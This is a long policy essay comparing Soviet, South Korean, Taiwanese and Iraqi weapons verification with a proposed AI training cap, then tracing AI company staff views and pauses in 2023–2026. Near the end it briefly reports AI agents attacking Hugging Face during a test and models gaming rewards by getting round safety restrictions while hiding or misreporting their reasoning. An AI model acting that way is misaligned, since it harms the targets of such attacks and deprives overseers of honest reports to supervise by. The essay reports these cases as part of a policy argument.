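*U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that the first account appeared that October in a small Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt that had contacts among émigrés. American analysts had not recognised the emergency from the satellite pictures and intercepted signals they collected that spring. Prompted by the émigrés' information, they went back to this material and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and a visit to the city by the defence minister.

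The evidence did not convince Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and long-time campaigner against biological weapons whom the CIA consulted. He doubted the second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. The Reagan administration was also accusing Soviet allies of spraying a poison called "yellow rain" in South-East Asia, a charge that Meselson helped to discredit. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present their explanation of tainted meat in the United States, and the next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

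Meselson got into Sverdlovsk only in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples from the victims even though the KGB had confiscated hospital records. The samples showed that the victims had breathed in the anthrax. Meselson and his colleagues then mapped where the victims had been and compared the map with weather records. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility to the edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak.

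That settled where the anthrax came from, fifteen years after the deaths, but it did not prove that the facility made weapons. Meselson estimated that the amount released was small enough to have come from defensive research, which the Convention allows. American specialists thought the release must have been far larger, and Alibek said that the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

The United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of breaking the ban in the 1980s but never took a formal complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet veto would have stopped it. The Soviet government closed the production plant and moved the work to Stepnogorsk, a remote town in Kazakhstan. American officials could show that something had gone wrong at one site, but they knew little about the network it belonged to. Wampler and Blanton conclude that even the Reagan administration's accusations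 understated the problem.

### Two defectors

Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 during a business trip to France. Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but Leitenberg dates it to late October, as does *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, Hoffman's (2010) collection of Kremlin papers. October fits the papers better, because they show officials preparing for awkward questions in December 1989. Pasechnik described a programme about ten times larger than Western intelligence had suspected.

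The Kremlin papers show how few officials were allowed to discuss the subject even in 1990. That January, the Soviet foreign ministry sent 15 people a draft with a passage that suggested telling the Americans that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and exchanging some information with them. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said. The foreign ministry withdrew the passage the next day, and two party officials complained that the deputy minister responsible had had no right to disclose such information.

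On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors protested formally in Moscow. The papers support this date, though Leitenberg gives mid-March. On 15 May Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials were lying to their president as well as to the world. That does not clear Gorbachev, because the Politburo had been discussing the weapons since 1986, and Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew the programme was illegal when he denied its existence to Western leaders. Those leaders and their officials raised the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991.

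The Soviet government finally allowed American and British experts to visit some facilities in January 1991. Their hosts kept up the deception, but the experts went home more suspicious. Even a short, carefully managed visit was therefore useful to people who already knew what to look for.

In December 1991 Alibek went on the return visit to the United States. By his account, he expected to find an American weapons programme and saw only abandoned or converted buildings. He resigned soon afterwards and left for America in 1992, where he confirmed what Pasechnik had said and added to it. His timing suggests that inspection can also show a country's own scientists that the other side isn't cheating. For almost twenty years the KGB had been able to tell Soviet scientists that the Americans were cheating, and Alibek stopped believing it after touring a few sites.

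Only two senior staff defected in about twenty years, out of a workforce of tens of thousands. Both ranked high enough to know a great deal, and both had been allowed to travel abroad, which most of their colleagues could not do.

### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

Boris Yeltsin, the first president of Russia, was party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak and believed that the KGB and the army had lied to him about it. He admitted the violation to President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 and banned the work by decree in April. Russian journalists were also investigating by then. *Genetic-Engineering Project for Obtaining Bacteriological Weapons Recalled* (Umnov, 1992) reports that *Komsomolskaya Pravda* began its inquiry after readers wrote in about a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. In May Yeltsin told an interviewer that "some of our experts did everything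 possible to prevent me from learning the truth."

After Yeltsin's decree, Russia told the United Nations that all offensive work had stopped, but in August the British foreign secretary and the American secretary of state wrote privately to their Russian counterpart that they were still worried. The Spectator (1993), which obtained the letters, suggested that the Russian government did not fully control Biopreparat. Leitenberg adds that Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme but left them in their posts.

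In September 1992, after further defections, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia agreed to open its military biological facilities. In return, Russia insisted on visiting American and British sites, including Pfizer plants. Russian negotiators then dragged out the talks until they lapsed in 1996. Yeltsin had lost interest, despite repeated appeals from President Clinton.

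The civilian institutes opened up because they wanted Western money to convert to peaceful work. The three main military laboratories stayed closed. After Vladimir Putin came to power, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and said that the Soviet programme had always been defensive. *Russia Biological Overview*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction, says that outsiders cannot be sure how much of the programme Russia has dismantled.

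### Scientists or generals

Ovchinnikov may well have saved the programme. Igor Domaradskij, who worked at Biopreparat, said the programme had become so unproductive in the late 1960s that the military command considered closing it. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Smirnov could not easily counter that argument with only the old methods to offer, and Ovchinnikov gave him new ones. Zilinskas reports that nearly all the former scientists he interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had done more than anyone else to win over the leadership.

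These witnesses, however, came from the civilian side and lacked the clearance to know how the leadership made its decisions. Pasechnik never read Ovchinnikov's memorandum and knew of it only from friends at the Academy of Sciences. The officers who ran the programme have either denied that it existed or called it defensive. If the generals had talked as freely as the biologists, Smirnov might look more important than Ovchinnikov.

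The armed forces were also less reluctant than Domaradskij's story implies. A secret decree of August 1967 had already called for the Soviet Union to match what Soviet leaders believed was an extensive American programme. The General Staff habitually copied new American weapons, and the Politburo under Leonid Brezhnev rarely questioned its requests. Military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength to win money for favoured projects. Military and political leaders were therefore already inclined to grant Ovchinnikov's request.

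A Soviet biologist could not have begun work without permission, whereas German officers had begun theirs in Russia before any cabinet agreed to it. The party approved appointments down to the head of a laboratory, and the state owned every building and paid every salary. The scientists' power came from telling the leadership what was possible and what the enemy was probably doing, on a subject few officials understood.

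Once the programme existed, it no longer depended on the scientists. Leitenberg attributes its survival to a small group of senior academicians, the 15th Directorate and the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated arms production. Ovchinnikov died in February 1988. Two years later the defence minister blocked the foreign ministry's modest attempt at openness, and in January 1992 military officials advised Yeltsin to keep the programme going. The scientists probably deserve much of the blame for the programme's expansion, but the military is more to blame for how long the violation lasted.

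The lack of inspection made the scientists' request easier to grant. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among six reasons for the Politburo's decision, along with the scientists' lobbying and the military's desire for new technology. Inspections would have raised the risk of exposure, and Soviet visits to American laboratories in the 1970s would have given sceptics in Moscow some evidence against the claim that the United States also had a secret programme. Under a training cap, AI researchers who wanted to resume forbidden work could likewise tell their government that a rival was secretly ahead, and officials would need a way to check.

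## Scientists under nuclear inspection in South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq

Unlike the ban on biological weapons, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 has inspectors. Countries that join it without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. Each government keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors check them with measurements, seals and cameras. South Korea's agreement with the IAEA covers nuclear material in all the country's peaceful activities, and its only purpose is to verify that none of it goes into weapons. For decades, though, inspectors mostly visited places that governments had declared. After discovering how much Iraq had hidden, the agency introduced a supplementary agreement in 1997 called the Additional Protocol. It requires governments to declare far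 more of their nuclear work and lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared places and take environmental samples. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send these to laboratories that can identify single particles of uranium or plutonium.

Scientists in South Korea, Taiwan and Iraq did forbidden work while the agency was inspecting their countries. The inspectors missed much of it at first.

### South Korea's unreported experiments

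On 23 August 2004, six months after its Additional Protocol came into force, South Korea told the IAEA that government scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, above the 0.7 per cent found in nature. Inspectors visited three times that autumn, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes their findings on this and older work.

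| Unreported work | Amount | How the agency learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–81 | 700 g of uranium powder, enriched to 0.72% | Its own enquiry, based on published sources |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | 2.5 kg of irradiated uranium containing about 0.7 g of plutonium | Particles in samples |
| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kg, not enriched | South Korean statements during the 2004 inspections |
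| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 200 mg, enriched to 10.2% on average and 77% at most | South Korea's declaration of August 2004 |

These experiments produced far too little material for a bomb. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one, and the laser experiments yielded about 20 milligrams. South Korea thought its scientists had less than 40 milligrams of plutonium in solution. But enriching uranium and separating plutonium are the two ways to make the explosive material for a nuclear weapon, and the agency's director general called the failure to report the experiments "a matter of serious concern".

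The plutonium work came to light first. In November 1997, the agency found two particles in samples from a Seoul laboratory that matched nothing South Korea had declared. The agency was cautious about the result because this kind of sampling was new. It raised the matter two years later, but South Korea did not admit to any plutonium work. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and this evidence eventually led the government to acknowledge, in March 2004, an experiment that was almost 22 years old. Rumours of the experiment had circulated among American intelligence officials since the early 1980s, according to *South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004), but had not led to an admission.

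The laser work stayed hidden for longer. Inspectors asked to visit the institute's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. It let them in after the protocol came into force but would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration. Officials still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material.

The science ministry needed a full account from the institute to write that declaration, which was due within 180 days. Kang and colleagues report that the institute confessed to the ministry in late June, after realising that the protocol would make the experiments hard to keep secret. They wrote this within weeks of the disclosure and partly inferred the institute's motives, but the timing supports their account. A duty to report would probably not have been enough alone. In 1982 South Korea had reported that a fuel assembly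 was still in its reactor, although scientists had already dissolved it. In 2004, inspectors could compare the paperwork with dust from the laboratory.

### Who authorised the work

According to an IAEA notice (2004), South Korea said that scientists had enriched the uranium without the government's knowledge. It later said the same about the plutonium. Calling the laser experiments "unauthorised" is misleading, because the institute's president had approved them. A diplomat quoted in The Irish Times' *South Korea made close to bomb-grade uranium* said that the institute's president also knew about the plutonium work. The laser experiments were part of a series of at least ten between 1993 and 2000, and about 14 scientists took part. The institute was a government laboratory, but it is unclear whether anyone above its president knew.

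The Arms Control Association's *IAEA*, an article on the agency's findings, reports that a diplomatic source in Vienna thought higher officials probably knew about the work. The source cited the number of government scientists, the expensive equipment and the earlier attempts to deceive inspectors. The refused visits also suggest that the government knew. But the officials who refused may have been relying on what the institute told them, and a ministry directing a secret programme would hardly have needed a confession in 2004 to learn of it. For the laser work, the government's claim of ignorance is plausible but unproven.

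It is harder to tell whether officials approved of the plutonium experiment. South Korea had run a secret weapons programme from 1974 until American pressure stopped it in 1976, as Kerr recounts in *IAEA Probes Seoul's Nuclear Program*, so officials in 1982 might well have approved of such an experiment. The government told the IAEA that the scientists had only wanted to satisfy their curiosity. It also said it had no records, and a South Korean official told Kerr that the scientists had died or left the country.

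If the government's account of the laser experiments is true, a small team hid forbidden work from its ministry for four years, and no member is known to have reported it. The team needed only a few kilograms of uranium, and the institute already used the necessary equipment for permitted research. To make material for a bomb this way, the team would have needed much larger equipment, which would have been harder to explain to the ministry. A small AI team using lawful chips for forbidden experiments would be in a similar position.

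### Chang Hsien-yi and Taiwan's bomb

Taiwan began working towards nuclear weapons after China tested one in 1964. Wu Ta-you, a scientist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek, persuaded him to drop a 1967 plan for producing plutonium, and some in the military later called Wu a traitor, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*. But the government then bought a research reactor from Canada, of the type that supplied the plutonium for India's first nuclear test, and hid the weapons work inside a civilian body, the Institute of Nuclear Energy Research.

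American and international inspectors caught Taiwan more than once. *The Taiwanese Nuclear Case* (Burr, 2007) uses declassified documents to describe a visit in January 1977. The inspectors noticed a concealed exit port in the pond that held the reactor's used fuel, which suggested that staff might be removing fuel rods to extract plutonium. Under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo agreed to shut down the reactor. The next year another team found signs of a secret enrichment programme, and Chiang had to promise that Taiwan did not intend to develop nuclear weapons.

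The work resumed, the reactor ran again, and in the 1980s Taiwan started building a secret plant to separate plutonium. In 1985 General Hau Pei-tsun ordered the nuclear institute to develop the ability to produce weapons within three to six months, the time the military thought it could hold out against a Chinese attack. These details come from the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, which summarises a book by David Albright and Andrea Stricker. Taiwan was too small for an underground nuclear test, so its designers relied on computer simulations and experiments with conventional explosives.

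Chang Hsien-yi, an army officer with an American doctorate in nuclear engineering, had led development of the simulation codes and became the institute's deputy director. He describes his work as an informant in a CNN interview, Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* (2025). As a student in the United States around 1970, he turned down a lunch invitation from a caller who, he later learned, worked for the CIA. He agreed to talk when the agency approached him again in 1980, took a thorough lie-detector test, and became a regular informant in 1984. Every few months he met a case officer in a Taipei safe house to answer questions about recent projects and check what the Americans had heard elsewhere. He also photographed documents.

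Chang had been enthusiastic about the bomb as a young man. He says he changed his mind because he believed China's warning that it would attack a nuclear-armed Taiwan, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident made him more certain. The Taipei Times (2017) reported that, at the launch of his memoirs, he said he had feared that "ambitious politicians might use nuclear weapons". Chang spied on his own country, so he has good reason to remember his motives as noble. Still, his fear was realistic, and it matches Washington's worry that General Hau would seize power after the death of Chiang Ching-kuo, who was by then president and in poor health.

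The CIA took Chang and his family out of Taiwan in January 1988, the month Chiang died. Farley (2019), in *Taiwan's 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability*, explains that American officials thought his information was specific enough to identify him. A trial would have embarrassed both governments. With his evidence, the United States pressed the new president, Lee Teng-hui, to end the programme. By late March Taiwan had stopped building the plutonium plant and closed the reactor, according to a press report summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988). Fifty trucks later filled the plant with concrete, using most of the island's output for a day.

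Albright calls Chang the most important informant in the case because his evidence was too strong for Taiwan to deny. According to a National Security Archive account, members of Taiwan's elite and West German diplomats also passed on intelligence. Chang's work made him particularly valuable, because environmental samples can reveal plutonium but cannot show that someone has written a computer program to simulate a bomb. Inspectors of a training cap would often face the same difficulty, because a finished training run leaves no residue on the chips.

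### Iraq's documents and defectors

Iraq had also signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's inspectors visited its main nuclear site, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They checked the declared material and found it in order. Meanwhile, thousands of people were working on a secret weapons programme, some of them in other buildings at the same site. Some of Iraq's leading scientists had little choice about taking part. Hussain al-Shahristani refused to help build a bomb and spent eleven years in prison, where he was tortured. Jafar Dhia Jafar, who had protested against Shahristani's arrest, was detained for about 20 months and then agreed to lead the enrichment work.

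After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA took charge of the nuclear inspections, and a new UN Special Commission handled the rest. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. An Iraqi engineer who had defected to American forces described the enrichment project, and satellite pictures helped inspectors follow the equipment as Iraqi crews moved it from site to site. On 28 June inspectors photographed a convoy of trucks carrying it away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Samples from Tuwaitha also contained uranium that no declared activity could explain. Iraq admitted the enrichment project on 7 July but said it was peaceful.

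Documents disproved that in September, when an inspection team searching offices in Baghdad found reports on the design of a nuclear weapon. When the inspectors refused to hand over the papers, Iraqi officials kept them in a car park for four days. Many of the scientists the inspectors interviewed gave evasive or false answers, often with government minders listening. But an inspector with a progress report could ask its author about a particular experiment, which was much harder to deny than work on bombs in general.

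The Special Commission used documents from outside Iraq to expose its biological weapons. Suppliers' records showed that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Faced with these figures, Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, but it denied putting them into weapons.

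Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. The Iraqi government hurried to disclose what it expected him to reveal. It acknowledged that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, and that it had planned in 1990 to make a nuclear bomb out of reactor fuel that the IAEA was inspecting. It blamed Kamel for the concealment and led inspectors to a farm where boxes held more than half a million pages of documents. Most of this came out before inspectors had interviewed Kamel, so his flight mattered mainly because his former colleagues could no longer be sure which lies inspectors would believe.

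When inspectors questioned him in Amman on 22 August, Kamel said that Iraq had destroyed all its forbidden weapons after the Gulf War, on his orders. This turned out to be essentially right, but inspectors could not take his word for it, because he had spent years deceiving them and Iraq had destroyed many of the weapons in secret without full records. He went home in February 1996 after Saddam promised him a pardon, and relatives killed him within days.

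### False testimony before the 2003 war

Inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. Without inspectors there, Western governments relied more on exiles. Khidhir Hamza, a nuclear scientist who had left in 1994, told the US Senate in 2002 that Iraq could have enough uranium for three bombs by 2005. Kamel had called him a professional liar in the Amman interview. In August 2002 Vice-President Dick Cheney cited Kamel as a source for the claim that Saddam was again seeking nuclear weapons, although Kamel had been dead for six years and had said the programme was over.

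The most damaging false witness was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, a chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. Al-Janabi, whom American intelligence code-named Curveball, told his German handlers that Iraq made biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trucks. The Germans passed his reports to the United States but did not let the CIA question him before the war. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell also relied on an Iraqi major for the claim about mobile laboratories, though the Pentagon's intelligence agency had labelled the major a fabricator in May 2002.

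UN inspectors had returned by then, and a few days after the speech they searched the site where Alwan said the trucks had operated. A wall blocked the route he had described, and samples showed no trace of biological agents. On 7 March the head of the IAEA told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. Their investigators searched the country for over a year and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had no stocks of chemical or biological weapons. In 2011 Alwan told The Guardian that he had made up his story to help bring Saddam down.

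Chang and Alwan both wanted to influence policy at home by talking to a foreign intelligence service, so sincerity about that goal is a poor test of an informant. Chang was more useful because he still held his post and could bring documents from it, and his handlers had four years to check his answers against other sources. Alwan had already left Iraq and had no documents to prove his main claim. One search of the site cast serious doubt on what he had been telling the Germans since 2000. But the search could not prove that Iraq had no mobile laboratories, and officials who already believed in them could assume that Iraq had moved them.

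### Pressure on governments after disclosure

Taiwan gave in because it depended on the United States. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, by refusing it could have lost its closest ally, the enriched uranium for its power reactors, and imports that its defence and civilian industries needed. Burr also thinks that protests to the head of government would have worked less well without this dependence. Yet the United States had nearly as much leverage over Taiwan in 1977, when the programme survived. The 1988 settlement lasted because it removed the means of making plutonium, and Chang's evidence had made it difficult for Taiwan to insist that they were civilian.

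South Korea faced much gentler treatment. It too relied on an American alliance and imported reactor fuel, and it had stopped the experiments before disclosing them. In a conclusion published on 26 November, the IAEA's board expressed serious concern but welcomed South Korea's cooperation, and it did not refer the case to the Security Council (IAEA, 2004). Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) complained that Iran, which the agency was investigating at the same time, had received far harsher treatment even though it had not enriched uranium to such a high level. Robert Einhorn, a former American official quoted in The New York Sun's *IAEA to Detail S. Korea's Secret Uranium Project*, had argued soon after the South Korean disclosure that Iran's violations were much larger and that its most senior leaders had directed them for 18 years. Einhorn's distinction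 is sound, but South Korea would probably have found it harder to make if it had been at odds with Washington.

The Security Council enforced its demands on Iraq with a trade embargo and the threat of air strikes. This pressure got inspectors into buildings they could not have entered under an ordinary safeguards agreement. But Saddam had less reason to confess fully, because American officials indicated that sanctions would continue for as long as he ruled. By 2003 the Bush administration wanted him gone even if inspectors found nothing.

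## What the staff of AI companies want, and what they have done, 2023–2026

The pessimistic argument about a training cap assumes that AI staff would oppose it. In the historical cases, much of what insiders wanted came out years later, from archives, interviews and memoirs, but AI researchers have argued in public, through open letters, resignation posts and essays. Many want slower AI development, but far fewer have said that they would accept a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, which dozens of existing models already exceed.

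### The revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, over doubts about his candour. Within days, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors brought him back and resigned. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire them all. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, and new members joined the board, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) recounts.

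The threat worked because OpenAI needed these employees and Microsoft would have let them continue the same research. A government that had banned frontier training would have much less to fear from a walkout, because the researchers would be refusing to do work it had already prohibited. If every country with enough chips had joined the cap, no other employer could lawfully hire them to do that work. But staff could still threaten to walk out unless their own company lobbied against a cap, and a company that had seen nine in ten employees sign such a letter would take the threat seriously.

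The OpenAI staff revolt over Altman's dismissal is weak evidence of how staff regard limits on AI, because the board had not proposed any. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, voted to dismiss Altman and later signed the letter against the board. Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, resigned in protest at the dismissal, and three years later, as chief scientist, he was asking AI companies to agree on limits. Employees had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman, money and fear that the company would collapse all gave staff reasons to sign, so nobody can tell how many would have signed if the board had stopped a dangerous training run.

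### Resignations and objections

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's research on controlling very powerful AI, left the company in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). The next month, a group that included nine current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to be more transparent and to protect whistleblowers. They did not ask for a limit on training. Several current employees signed anonymously because they feared retaliation, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported.

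Few people quit over their fears about the technology. Holod's *СМИ* (2025) cites an Axios count of at least ten people, including some executives, who had left leading AI companies for this reason by June 2025. Leike moved to Anthropic, which also trains frontier models. Researchers who distrusted one company's caution could continue frontier research at another, which they could not do under a cap.

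Staff who stayed could sometimes influence their company's decisions. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety team warned its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to go on sale, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, but he held the model back for more tests. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025).

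### The letter of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), their employees warned that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to back international work on technical and governance methods that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world might need "the option to buy time".

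One version of the letter carries 1,171 names. A day after it appeared, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), reported 1,224 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories included Pachocki and Mark Chen, who run research at OpenAI; the chief scientist of Meta's AI division; Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer; and Amodei and several of his co-founders. Signing took less courage than it had in 2024 because so many bosses were on the list.

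The total combines staff from companies of very different sizes, including Google, which employs well over 100,000 people, so it doesn't show what share of any one company's staff signed. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to research their draft forbids. As a rough comparison, the 1,224 signatories would be 12 per cent of 10,000 such people, but little more than 2 per cent of 50,000. Both shares are far below the 90 per cent who signed for Altman in 2023.

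Signing committed nobody to change their own work. Some signatories clearly wanted more than tools. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the letter that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, gave a milder reason, that the letter would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed.

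In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz argues that most signatories want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents do, and object only to a far steeper acceleration. He quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to a car already travelling at 65 miles an hour. If Mowshowitz is right, a signatory could oppose the draft agreement, which would forbid anyone to train another DeepSeek-V3, without contradicting the letter.

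Even so, the letter could help supporters of a cap. Either policy would require ways to check what other companies and countries are training. Insiders are best placed to invent these, so researchers who now oppose a cap might develop the methods used to enforce one.

### The argument over pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

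Amodei proposed that each company give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and the rate of progress, and their governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling later models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

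Altman took a similar position. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he said pacing meant slower progress than OpenAI could otherwise make, but not stopping. He disclosed that OpenAI now wrote a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work was safe, before any reinforcement learning run likely to make a model much more capable. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.) Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported Amodei.

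Associated Press' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that others in the industry disagreed. The most powerful opponent was President Trump, who rejected a slowdown because, he said, "whoever wins AI wins". Some critics suspected that Amodei was advertising his company before it sold shares to the public. Others thought pacing was far too weak and wanted to stop the technology entirely.

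The suspicion about motives is worth taking seriously because OpenAI and Anthropic were ahead of everyone else. If all companies agreed to slow down from where they stood, those two would keep their lead. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would remove much of it, since other developers had already reached that level and nobody could lawfully go beyond it. Executives, and staff who own shares, can therefore sincerely fear AI and still prefer the form of restraint that hurts their own companies least.

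### Whether staff resisted the pauses

OpenAI slowed its own work several times in 2026. It paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that a new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking, according to 80,000 Hours (2026), a non-profit that gives career advice. In September it temporarily stopped training and testing its most capable models. Later that month it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version, over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

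On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work had not progressed enough by then. He said no incident had prompted it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

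No staff revolt against any of these pauses has become public. Most of the dissent reported in the press came from people who wanted more caution. In late November Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that some employees wanted the companies to stop training new models. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* summarises their reasons: models in training were finding ways to earn rewards by getting round safety restrictions, and some also hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it, which made them harder to supervise.

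Other employees thought these problems could be solved. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* describes a broader conflict between worried workers and managers determined to keep their place in the race. Axios's report cannot show how common each view is, because its sources were anonymous and contented employees have less reason to call a journalist. It does show that at least some insiders would go further than their chief executives, who have both said they do not want to stop.

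The lack of resistance is weaker evidence, because the pauses required little of anyone. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees, most of them from the teams that train and run its models, to alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions), security and monitoring. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that it was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects on new models continued during the delay. A researcher at Anthropic could reasonably expect to be working on the next frontier run within two months, whereas a cap might prevent that work for the rest of their career.

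### Two proposals on one day

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced the delay and proposed American legislation. The law would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also set speed limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and pace frontier development as a whole. Regulators could block the training of a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

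Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help create later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their proposal a few hours later. They called for limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said these limits should rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first test would be whether people could reliably monitor the model's behaviour. The essay built on one that Pachocki had published on 22 November, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that they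 would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future by building it.

They suggested setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. In general, perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that came next. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI calls perplexity the closest thing it has to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress on the measure.

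Unlike a FLOP cap, a limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would account for more efficient algorithms that produce better models with the same computation. But an inspector could measure perplexity only once training was under way, whereas a developer can estimate FLOP beforehand. All companies would also have to use the same test text and keep it out of their training data. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without improving its text prediction, which is a good reason to use other tests as well, as OpenAI proposes.

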